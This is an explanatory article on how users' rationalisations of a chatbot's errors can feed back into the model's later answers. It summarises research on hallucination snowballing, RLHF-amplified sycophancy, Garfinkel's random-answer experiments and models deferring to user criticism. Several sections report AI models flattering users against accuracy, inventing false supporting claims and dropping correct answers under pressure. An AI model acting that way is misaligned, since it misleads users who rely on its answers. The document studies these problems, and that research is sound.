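# Feedback loops between human reasoning and AI outputs: how users' rationalisations can reinforce a model's errors

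## How the loop works

A conversation between a person and an AI chatbot can become a feedback loop in which both add support to a false statement. The chatbot's language model makes an error. The user assumes that the output makes sense, thinks of a reason why it might be true, and types that reason into the chat. The model's next answer depends on a conversation that contains both the error and the user's defence of it, so the error can grow.

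Most research covers one part of this loop, or the broader case in which a user and a chatbot increasingly agree with each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) come close to describing the whole loop. They argue that a chatbot's replies can strengthen a user's beliefs, which the user then brings back into the conversation, where they shape the chatbot's next reply. However, their loop doesn't have to start with a mistake by the model, as the one discussed here does.

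### An invented example

In this invented example, a sales analyst at a Canadian retailer uploads a spreadsheet and asks a chat model for a summary. The summary is mostly right, but it contains a false claim that the March total excludes Ontario. The Ontario rows are in the file and account for $300,000 of the $900,000 in March sales.

The analyst finds the remark odd. Opening the spreadsheet would settle the matter in a minute, but the analyst first thinks of a plausible explanation, that Ontario must report a month late. The analyst writes this in the chat and asks for an April forecast.

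The model now bases a forecast on the late-reporting explanation. It treats the 900,000 dollars as the other provinces' sales, adds 300,000 for the Ontario figures that are supposedly still to come, and projects April from a base of 1.2 million, which is a third too high. It also recommends moving Ontario's earlier figures back by one month, which would introduce errors into months that were correct.

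The loop has three links. The *first error* is the model's false remark about Ontario. The *rationalisation* is the analyst's story about late reporting. A rationalisation is a reason that a person supplies after the fact to make an output seem sensible, without checking whether it is true. The last link is *conditioning*, which means that the model's next output depends on everything in the conversation so far, including the false remark and the analyst's story.

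The remark "March excludes Ontario" describes a gap in one month, but the story "Ontario reports a month late" is a rule about how the company works, so it affects every month in the file. Still, the loop may not close. The model may recheck the spreadsheet and flag that the Ontario rows are there, or the analyst may notice that 1.2 million is implausible.

### What the model reads before it answers

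Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The software selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The *context* is the text the model receives before it starts its answer. For the forecast, the context consists of the spreadsheet, the request for a summary, the summary with its false remark, and the analyst's reply.

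The model learns these probabilities by predicting the next token in very large collections of text. Dohnány and colleagues note that this objective favours plausible completions over accurate ones. This tendency helps explain *hallucination*, in which a model presents a false statement as fact.

The model's earlier answers and the user's replies enter the context in largely the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, explains that the interface keeps no record of the conversation by default, so the developer's program sends the whole history with each request. Developers can also write earlier answers themselves and present them as the model's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a similar message format. Each message has a role (such as user or assistant), its content and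 a few technical fields, but no field records whether anyone has checked the content. When the model generates the forecast, the false remark is part of the text it works from.

The equality does not extend to instructions, because OpenAI gives the user's messages authority to direct the model and gives the model's own earlier messages none. This ranking does not apply to facts, but facts and instructions are hard to separate in practice. For example, "Ontario reports late, so allow for that" combines a false claim with an instruction, and under OpenAI's rules the model should follow it unless there is reason to suspect a mistake. The user's rationalisation can therefore have an authority that the model's original error lacked.

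OpenAI states that when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, the software cuts the history and gives priority to the newest and most relevant parts. A long chat could therefore keep the story about late reporting but lose the spreadsheet that refutes it.

A model can also build on its own error without the user's help. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) assembled questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one further false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT could identify 67 per cent of its own as false and GPT-4 87 per cent. Most of these claims therefore came from commitment to an earlier answer rather than from missing knowledge. Those models are old, but *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that the effect becomes stronger as models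 get larger.

The support a model adds for a false statement can be quite specific. In the experiments in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the context linked The Hague to Douglas County, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick invented a village called The Hague in Nebraska to make this fit. Llama claimed independent knowledge of the false statement in about 15 per cent of the answers that followed one (roughly 9 per cent after the researchers' correction), well above the rate for the other models. The researchers supplied the false statements in these trials and nobody gave reasons for them, so the result concerns only the effect of having a false statement in the context.

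### Why training on human approval can favour agreement

After the first phase of training, developers usually tune a chat model using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score sample answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the chat model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If the judges tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model gives such answers higher scores, and the chat model learns to produce more of them. The result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

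Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions under which this happens. In an idealised version of the procedure, the tuned model gives answer *y* to conversation *x* with probability

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*)),

where π_base is the model before tuning, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the tuning. When β is small, tuning makes agreement with a false belief more common if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

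Suppose every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, and β is 1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. A model that agreed half the time before tuning would now agree 73 per cent of the time, while one that agreed 1 per cent of the time would reach only 2.7 per cent. In percentage points, tuning changes most where the model already gave both kinds of answer fairly often. One company's reporting schedule is likely to be such a case, since a model's general training would rarely cover it.

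Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction. They took factual questions, added pressure from the user towards a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers received the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Selecting the best-scoring of many samples made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the majority, where the correcting answers scored higher.

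OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released in April 2025, that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It judged that the ratings had probably amplified the shift, but the update included several other changes, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

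In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements and separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. Preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. But on invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment favoured the less validating one by 2.3 points. Whether training on approval produces sycophancy seems to depend a good deal on who judges the answers and which conversations they judge.

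The loop can occur without sycophancy, because even a model with no learned tendency to agree would compute the forecast from a context that contains the story about late reporting. Sycophancy makes the model less likely to challenge that story.

### Related but different problems

The user contributes nothing to an isolated hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simple example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for a date, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. None of these answers built on another. If the analyst had ignored the remark about Ontario, it would have remained an isolated error like these.

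The analyst could also have copied the remark into a slide and moved on. That would be plain over-reliance, in which the user accepts an output but adds nothing to it. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, found that users passed on outputs with minimal verification when a deadline was close or the stakes were low. The study describes model errors and user shortcuts as reinforcing each other. The loop is similar, except that the user adds a new claim to the context by rationalising the error.

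With sycophancy, the user's belief comes first. The analyst might have opened the conversation by saying that Ontario reports late, and the model might have agreed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of delusional spirals, which are long chatbot conversations in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. In each round, the user first expresses an opinion, and a sycophantic chatbot then gives the reply that most strengthens it.

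The distinction is harder to apply in the middle of a conversation. Once the analyst has typed the story about late reporting, they are a user with a false belief, and a model that endorses that belief is sycophantic by Shapira and colleagues' definition. Someone who saw only the last two messages could not tell the cases apart, because the evidence that the belief grew out of the model's mistake is in the earlier messages.

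Other loops run more slowly because they pass through something outside the conversation. Some assistants store information about a user and insert it into later chats. If the software saved the note that Ontario reports a month late, the error could return in June with no sign of its source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching user profile, placed directly before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Those profiles described the user and contained no stored mistake, so the finding is only indirect evidence that saved errors can return this way. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Loops are slower still when users' ratings or texts become training material for a later model.

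### What evidence for the whole loop must show

Evidence for the complete loop has to meet a test with three parts:

- the error came from the model;
- the user supplied a new reason for it;
- the model's later error was larger than it would have been without that reason.

A researcher needs the conversation from its beginning and some independent knowledge of the truth to tell where the error originated. If the user hinted at the false claim before the model stated it, the case counts as sycophancy. The user must also supply a new reason, such as "Ontario must report late", so a reply that merely accepts or repeats the output, such as "OK, so no Ontario", doesn't qualify.

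The requirement of a larger error is the most demanding, because it calls for a comparison with a conversation that did not take place. Let *L* be the size of the model's later error, *e* the first error, *r* the rationalisation and *n* a neutral reply, such as a bare request for the April forecast. The average error must then satisfy

E[*L* | *e*, *r*] > E[*L* | *e*, *n*].

Both versions contain the first error, which matters because a model may build on its own mistake without the user's help, as Zhang and colleagues showed. If the forecast after a neutral reply also starts from 1.2 million dollars, the analyst's story did not increase that figure. If it starts from 900,000 dollars, the story accounts for the whole difference. Each version needs many runs because the model can give different answers to the same context.

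Researchers can run such comparisons fairly easily because they can edit a conversation before sending it to the model. Two existing designs come close to this test. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) compares language models with and without their own failed command in the transcript, but no user defends the command. Chandra and colleagues compare their sycophantic bot with one that generates random claims, so the user's beliefs don't affect its output.

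Each method has a different limitation. When researchers write the false statement themselves, they control the comparison, but the error no longer comes from the model. They can instruct a language model to play the user and supply many reasons, but these are poor evidence of what people would write. With logs of real conversations, they can establish that the model erred first and that a person then explained the error away, but to measure what the explanation added, they would have to replay the conversation without it.

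## Experiments in which people make sense of random or false output

Researchers can study rationalisation by giving people random or false output and recording how they explain it. Random output is useful because it carries no information, so any meaning people find in it must come from them. Most of these experiments are older than today's language models, and they concern the human part of the feedback loop, the user's rationalisation.

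### Garfinkel's random counsellor

In the late 1950s the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel invited students to ask a counsellor for advice and gave them random answers. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019) describes the procedure. He wrote the paper for a congress in 1959, but it was not published in full until 2019.

Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that the Department of Psychiatry was exploring new ways to advise people on personal problems. He falsely presented the experimenter as a student counsellor in training. Each student described a serious problem and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions, which the experimenter answered over an intercom from the next room. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom so that the experimenter could not hear, and recorded a comment on tape.

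Garfinkel had fixed the order of the answers beforehand with a table of random numbers, so they had nothing to do with the questions. Students who asked the same number of questions received the same series of answers.

His paper includes two sessions in full. One student, who was Jewish, asked about dating a girl who was not. The other had poor grades in physics and was thinking of switching to mathematics. Both students received the same first nine answers in the same order, and each heard them as advice about his own problem.

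| | Answer | Student with the girlfriend | Physics student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Should I go on dating her? | Should I change my major? |
| 2 | Yes | Should I discuss it further with my father? | Can I get a physics degree if I must take nuclear physics? |
| 3 | Yes | If he agrees but doesn't seem to mean it, should I still date her? | Could I improve my study habits? |
| 4 | Yes | Should my mother find out what he really thinks? | Do I have enough incentive to get the degree? |
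| 5 | No | Should I tell her about the trouble at home? | Could I study successfully at home? |
| 6 | No | If we marry, should I ask her to convert? | Should I come to school every evening to study? |
| 7 | Yes | Should we raise our children in a neutral religion? | Should I study in the campus library? |
| 8 | No | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? |
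| 9 | No | Should we tell our children about the difference, or just raise them in the new religion? | In that case, can I still get the degree? |

The first student was told to stop dating the girl, and two answers later to continue even if his father only pretended to approve. He had expected the later answer to be no, and suggested that the counsellor did not know how sensitive his father was. His ninth question offered two alternatives, and the answer was "no", which did not choose between them. He agreed with it anyway and explained why the children should be told.

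The physics student was told that he could improve his study habits and later that he could not. He accepted the later answer and, on that basis, asked whether he could still get the degree. The answer was no, the reverse of what he had been told earlier. He then asked whether he should leave school, and the answer was yes. In his closing comments he said he had "felt all along" that inventing, the work he wanted to do, did not require a degree.

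Across the ten sessions, students explained contradictions by supposing that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or did not know enough about the case. Sometimes they blamed the wording of their own question. If an answer was unclear, they waited for later answers to clarify it. They also credited the counsellor with ideas that came from their own questions. For example, the physics student asked about evening study at school, and the counsellor answered no. The student reported this as the counsellor's advice, although only the student had mentioned studying.

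Garfinkel called this way of reasoning the *documentary method of interpretation*, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats a remark as a sign, or "document", of some pattern behind it, and then uses that pattern to interpret the remark. The analyst in the Ontario example takes the remark that March excludes Ontario as a sign that the province reports late, and then finds the remark sensible because late reporting would explain it. Each appears to support the other, although the analyst has gained no new evidence for either. Garfinkel argued that social scientists, and not just naive students, rely on this method, especially when they work from conversations.

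Some students suspected a trick but were reluctant to act on the suspicion. It faded when the answers made good sense, and was least likely to last when the answers matched what a student already thought or wanted to do. After Garfinkel's team revealed the deception, the students were embarrassed, and all were surprised at how much of the "advice" they had supplied themselves.

Garfinkel presented the experiment as a demonstration that deliberately exaggerated the method. He reported few counts and had no comparison group with a real counsellor. His results therefore show that people can find coherent advice in random answers, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

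The rationalisations also had no way of affecting the answers. The students made their comments with the microphone unplugged, and the order of the answers was already fixed. If *r* is a rationalisation and *n* a neutral reply, then

P(next answer is yes | *r*) = P(next answer is yes | *n*).

The loop therefore could not form. Even so, the physics student began by asking about changing his major and ended by concluding that he should leave school, because he built the answers into his later questions. An experiment on the full loop would have to show that a responsive source adds to the drift a person produces alone.

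### ELIZA and LYRIC

Garfinkel later worked with programs whose replies did depend on what the user typed. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs this work from printouts, notes and recordings in his archive. He had been running random-answer experiments since 1946, and in 1967 he began to study ELIZA, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

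ELIZA searched each message for keywords and followed a script to produce a reply. In its best-known script, it imitated a psychotherapist. If the user mentioned a mother or father, it printed a question about the family. If it found no keyword, it could print a phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum was surprised that some of his office workers wanted time alone with ELIZA, although they knew it was a program. He concluded that even brief exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people.

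Garfinkel disagreed. He thought users were treating each reply as a response to what they had just written, and assuming their partner was competent until something went clearly wrong, as people do in any conversation. In a recorded discussion in 1968, he compared the exchange to a duet and argued that nobody could understand what ELIZA was doing "until you get the other violinist".

If Weizenbaum was right, better information about the program should protect most users from the feedback loop, but if Garfinkel was right, people may keep finding sense in the replies even when they know how the program works. The office workers' behaviour fits Garfinkel's view, but the evidence is only anecdotal. Eisenmann and colleagues mention that the privacy of talking to a machine may also have attracted the workers.

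In 1969 Garfinkel and his student William Korn experimented with LYRIC, a teaching program at the University of California, Los Angeles. They tried to make conversations break down to expose the work people normally do to keep them going. In one run Garfinkel typed little more than hesitations such as "Uh" and "Well". LYRIC at one point replied, "I understand perfectly. Tell me more." and eventually printed "MACHINE DOWN". Korn also wrote two scripts that randomised the replies, much as Garfinkel had randomised the counsellor's answers.

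The archive holds fifteen LYRIC runs, and the work probably ended because a grant application failed. All the runs were trials without a sample of outside users, so they provide little evidence about how ordinary users explain strange output. They do show how a program can print replies that would fit almost any message, which leaves the user to work out what they mean.

ELIZA came closer to a feedback loop than the random counsellor did, because a user's words could change its next reply. But its therapist script mostly produced questions and prompts to continue. It produced few factual claims that a user could defend and that could then be developed in later replies.

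### Machines that supposedly read feelings

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, used a mood meter on a web page instead of a counsellor. They asked twelve people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, and told them an intelligent algorithm was assessing how positive or negative the writing was. In fact, the needle moved at random with every word of more than four characters, and a small bias slowly pushed the reading in a positive or negative direction.

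Participants rated the meter's accuracy from 1 to 7. The median was 5, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people rated the meter accurate as rated it inaccurate. Chance probably explains part of this. If the meter is equally likely to drift up or down, it will end up on the correct side for about half of clearly cheerful or gloomy texts.

The participants' comments are better evidence of rationalisation. One person excused the meter by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another called the meter somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, but then decided it was "rather accurate" because the other two had been very positive.

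Springer and colleagues identify two ways in which people came to trust the meter. One was to test it by typing emotional words and watching the needle. A participant saw it rise after "father" and again after "trust", and found an obvious reason each time. This is a weak test because, ignoring the small bias, a random needle would rise after both words one time in four. People who notice the successes and excuse the failures can therefore come to trust a meaningless device by testing it.

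Three other participants seemed to believe, from their comments, that the algorithm could detect their real feelings even when their words did not express them. One had received a very negative reading and wrote that the text alone should have scored closer to neutral, but also that the week had been emotionally hard. Springer and colleagues interpret this as a belief in an almost all-knowing algorithm. That may be right, although the participant did not state such a belief directly.

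Some participants were not convinced. The one who had typed "father" and "trust" eventually decided that the meter was wrong, but still described moments when it had met expectations. Springer and colleagues report little else about the sceptics, so it is unclear why they doubted the meter. The study was a pilot with twelve participants. Four came from the researchers' own contacts and used versions that changed from one person to the next, and the other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Nobody used a working meter for comparison, and the random meter, like the counsellor, could not respond to the excuses people made for it.

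Unlike *Dice in the Black Box*, *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) compared groups. Its 64 participants received feedback based on electrodermal activity, the electrical changes in the skin that accompany sweating. The researchers presented the same type of data as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without interpretation. The label significantly influenced what people said they felt. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

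The signal in this study was real but ambiguous, because both excitement and stress can produce it. Accepting a label is not yet a rationalisation, but the result suggests that people may have trouble checking one. They would normally compare it with their own feelings, and here the label had already influenced how they described those feelings.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

People rationalise even when no machine or adviser is involved. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

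Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including every later report of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*. Raters who did not know which trials involved a switch found that participants explained their supposed choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones.

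Some explanations referred to features that only the wrong face had, so those features could not have been the reason for the original choice. Others fitted only the face the person had chosen, and many were general enough to apply to either. The explanations therefore do not show that everyone who missed a switch invented a new reason.

In a later experiment with jam and tea, Hall et al. (2010, *Magic at the Marketplace*) secretly switched the contents of the containers before asking people to sample their chosen product again while explaining their choice. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

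The analyst in the Ontario example notices that the model's remark is odd and explains it anyway, whereas most participants in the choice blindness experiments did not notice that anything was wrong. Garfinkel's students are the closer parallel, because they often said an answer surprised them before they found a reason for it.

### Wrong answers from current chatbots

Few experiments seem to have recorded how people explain strange answers from current chatbots. Recent studies instead describe the errors themselves or what users expect of the software.

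*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) examined answers from four chatbots over three rounds of prompts. Many of the errors looked like sensible answers. For example, when asked about refunds for a delayed bus journey, Le Chat gave the rules for flights and an incorrect telephone number for the bus company. A user could easily assume that the same rules apply to buses. The researchers' catalogue of errors shows that chatbots give answers that users could rationalise in this way, but not how often users do so.

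*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that chatbot answers seem reasonable partly because they often come with their own justifications. If a user describes a car that won't start, the model may list possible causes and conclude that the battery is the most likely. This resembles an explanation a person would give, so users tend to accept it.

The argument is philosophical and includes no experiment, but it suggests that Garfinkel's results apply to chatbots only in part. His students heard only yes or no, so they had to supply all the reasons. When a chatbot gives its own reasons, the user has less to add and may simply accept the answer, which would be over-reliance rather than the feedback loop. Users' rationalisations may matter most when an answer is odd and comes without a reason, like the remark about Ontario.

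Users' misconceptions about the software can also make an error seem deliberate. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) looked for misconceptions in programming conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Human reviewers found at least one possible misconception in 450 of 754 conversations. A language model had first selected conversations likely to contain misconceptions, so this proportion can't be applied to users in general. The reviewers also had to infer what users believed from what they typed.

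### Conditions that favour rationalisation

The experiments suggest several conditions under which people are more likely to explain an error than to challenge it. Few of the studies varied these conditions separately, so the size of each one's effect is uncertain.

In most of these experiments, people believed that the source was competent. Garfinkel's students thought they were talking to a counsellor, and users of the mood meter thought an intelligent algorithm was reading their text. People can keep this belief after a strange answer if they blame the answer on missing information. The student who decided that the counsellor did not know his father could continue to trust the counsellor's judgement.

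But people differ in how far they defer to authority. In Garfinkel's doctoral research, which Eisenmann and colleagues also describe, participants heard a recorded interview with a rude applicant to medical school, then learned that an expert considered him one of the best candidates. Some reinterpreted their first impression to match the expert's, while others struggled with the conflict and questioned both the expert's judgement and their own.

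People may start with a favourable assumption about an AI system even if nobody vouches for it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect an AI to make the same decisions they would, unless they have information to the contrary. They tested a mathematical version of this theory by asking people to predict how an AI had labelled photographs, using maps that highlighted the parts of each image that mattered most to its decision. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

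When people can see what a photograph shows and expect the AI to agree with them, they are expecting it to be right. But the AI had mislabelled 59 of the 89 photographs, a proportion the researchers chose for the experiment. The theory concerns image labels rather than conversation, but it suggests that a user might look for a sensible reason behind an odd answer because they assume the AI reached it the way a person would.

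Ambiguous output makes such a reason easier to find, because a bare "no", a drifting needle and a change in skin conductance each fit many explanations. But people can miss even a clear discrepancy. In the experiment with photographs, participants were no better at detecting a switch between two very different faces than between two similar ones.

A rationalisation also survives more easily when it cannot be checked quickly. The physics student could not find out that afternoon whether he would ever get a degree. But people can miss errors even when a check is available. People given unlimited time to choose between faces detected more switches than those given two or five seconds, but they caught no more than 27 per cent at the time, even when the faces were also dissimilar. People in the jam study missed switches even though they could taste the jam. Johansson and colleagues observe that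 participants became suspicious and more watchful once they had caught one switch. A plausible explanation can prevent this change by removing the reason to look further, which is why the analyst does not open the spreadsheet.

In Garfinkel's experiment, students were least likely to remain suspicious of the random answers when those answers happened to match their preferences. A sycophantic chatbot would produce such matches far more often than chance.

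Finally, nearly all the experiments concerned personal matters: relationships, study plans, moods or tastes. People can usually find a memory that fits a statement about themselves, and there may be no independent record to contradict it. None of the experiments compared a personal subject with an impersonal one, such as last month's sales. The results therefore apply more directly to someone who asks a chatbot about their own life than to the analyst, whose file contains the Ontario figures.

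## Experiments on how models continue from a flawed conversation

Unlike Garfinkel's random answers, a language model's answers can respond to a user's explanations. Experiments on the model's part of the feedback loop test how the model continues when its context contains an error or a user's comment on one.

The experiments concern three effects. A model may repeat an error, or make new ones, because its earlier errors are in the context. It may defer to the user, keeping or changing an answer according to what the user says about it. Its stated views may also shift as a conversation gets longer. In the Ontario example, the inflated forecast could come from the model's false remark alone, from the analyst's story about late reporting, or, in a much longer chat, from the accumulated text on the subject.

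### Repeating and extending its own errors

*Feedback That Backfires* examines agents, language models that carry out tasks by sending commands, or "calls", to other software. When a call fails, the software usually adds the call and an error message to the transcript and prompts the model to continue. Developers expect the error message to make the model less likely to repeat the call.

The study tested this with six small models, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models worked in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. For each task, the researcher prepared a faulty tool call, such as one with a missing argument. He then computed the probability that the model would write exactly that call, before and after the failed attempt appeared in the transcript.

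All six models became more likely to write the failed call again, by 17.38 nats on average. Each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72, so an increase of 17.38 nats multiplies it by about 35 million. The factor is large because a call consists of many tokens, and any exact sequence of tokens is very improbable to begin with. For each token, the odds rose by a factor of about 2.8.

Two other measures are easier to interpret. Among four candidate calls, including the correct one, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the software always selected the most probable token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure. The rate varied widely between models, as the smallest did so in 43 per cent of cases and two of the others never did.

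To find out why, the study replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." The failed call still became 14.5 nats more likely, 83 per cent of the full effect. The models were mostly copying text already in the transcript, and it made little difference whether the transcript described the call as a failure. The correct call also became more likely, by only 4.3 nats, because it shared most of its wording with the failed one.

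In a second test, three of the models had to repair short computer programs. The error messages did push the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the median effect of copying was about 61 times as large.

Extra copies of the failed call made repetition more likely. If the error message quoted the call, so that it appeared twice, repetition became another 0.71 nats more likely. If the same call failed twice, the increase was 3.33 nats. No user took part in these tests, but they suggest one way a rationalisation could reinforce an error. An analyst who writes "March must exclude Ontario because the province reports late" adds a second copy of the false claim to the context, however good the explanation is.

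The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. A line fitted through all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but the study warns against relying on this estimate, because leaving out a single model moves it to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. The result is therefore weak evidence about the much larger models behind today's main chatbots.

A repeated error also does not necessarily grow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier errors lead to new ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned English words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. To count only new errors, they marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

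The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell consistently as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models performed better with long histories, but their size did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors.

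In earlier experiments on snowballing hallucinations by Zhang and colleagues (2023), models added false claims to justify an initial wrong answer. The errors in the running total were not connected in this way, because each turn introduced a new word with its own number. A flawed conversation can therefore make a model less accurate even when the model is not justifying an earlier claim.

The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues tested *reasoning models*, which generate intermediate working before they answer. Qwen3 models with this "thinking" mode switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result rather than to continue the text plausibly. Another possible reason they give is that the software removes the working from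 earlier turns, so the model works through each new turn independently. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not have the same benefit.

This suggests that a reasoning model could produce a sound April forecast by going back to the spreadsheet and ignoring its own remark about Ontario. But the running-total task was unusually favourable, because the context always contained the dictionary and nobody commented on the wrong answers or gave reasons for them.

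Evidence from factual questions is weaker. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked models series of questions in which neighbouring questions were on similar topics. They then compared how often a wrong answer followed another wrong answer and how often it followed a right one. If earlier answers have no influence, the two rates should be equal:

P(wrong | previous answer wrong) = P(wrong | previous answer right).

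On a set of trivia questions, three open-weight models answered incorrectly 44 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after a right one. On a second set, the rates were 74 and 62 per cent. One of the three was a Qwen3 model with thinking switched on. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved broadly similarly.

However, questions on the same topic are often equally hard for a model, which could produce this pattern even without any influence from earlier answers. The carryover weakened when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, which fits both explanations. Sinha and colleagues' result is more convincing because they changed the errors in the history while keeping the task the same.

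Reasoning models can also get stuck repeating their own reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics competition. At low temperature, when a model nearly always picks the most probable token, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got stuck repeating text verbatim in 76 per cent of its answers. A related model with 32 billion parameters did so in 37 per cent.

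In one example, a model made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. Such looping decreased at higher temperatures, where the model selects tokens more randomly. Thinking may therefore protect a model from errors in its earlier answers but not from errors in its current reasoning.

### Deferring to the user

In the experiments so far, the model was influenced only by earlier text that nobody defended. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, added a user who judged the model's answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the product of a chemical reaction and tested it on 5,000 reactions. After each answer, they sent a second message that called the answer right, called it wrong, hinted at a problem or just asked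 for a review. They sent every kind of message in response to both right and wrong answers, so the messages contained no information about the chemistry.

The table gives the results for the fully trained model.

| Second message | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Please review your answer | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| There may be an issue | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Your answer is incorrect | 32.3% | 6.4% |
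| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 30.1% | 5.8% |
| Your answer is correct | 2.6% | 1.7% |

When told its answer was incorrect, the model changed about a third of its right answers and fixed few of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 9.2 percentage points lower than after the neutral request. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the model treated criticism as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence to weigh.

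The loss was 3.7 points after the first stage of training and 9.2 points after the last, in which the researchers trained the model to prefer its own correct answers to its incorrect ones. That stage did not use human ratings, so a model can become more deferential without any training on human approval.

The bottom row of the table is the closest to the feedback loop, because a user who rationalises an error treats a wrong answer as right. Calling the wrong answer correct made almost no difference. The model repaired 1.7 per cent of its wrong answers after the message called them correct, and 1.8 per cent after a neutral request for a review.

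One reason is that the wrong answers were already very stable, so the user's approval could add little. When the model attempted the same reactions again without its first answer in the context, it got 17.4 per cent of them right. It also got wrong 25.1 per cent of the reactions it had first got right, compared with 3.6 per cent in a neutral review. The model seems to have kept its answers, right or wrong, because they were in the conversation, although the request for a review also invited it to restate them.

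Aneesh and colleagues tested only this small, specialised model's responses to feedback. They measured how well Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra predicted the reactions, but not how those models reacted to praise or criticism.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested several general-purpose models on short factual questions. The design separates the user's attitude towards the model's answer from any answer the user gives. The simulated user asked the question again, agreed ("Yes, that's correct"), objected without offering an alternative, or supplied a right or wrong answer.

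The supplied answer affected the results far more than the attitude did. Agreeing or asking again repaired almost no errors, while supplying the correct answer repaired at least four times as many in every combination of full-size model and question set that Tran retained for analysis. Supplying a plausible wrong answer led models to change many right answers to wrong ones. Objecting without supplying an answer also led models to give up right answers and did not help them correct wrong ones, much as in the chemistry study.

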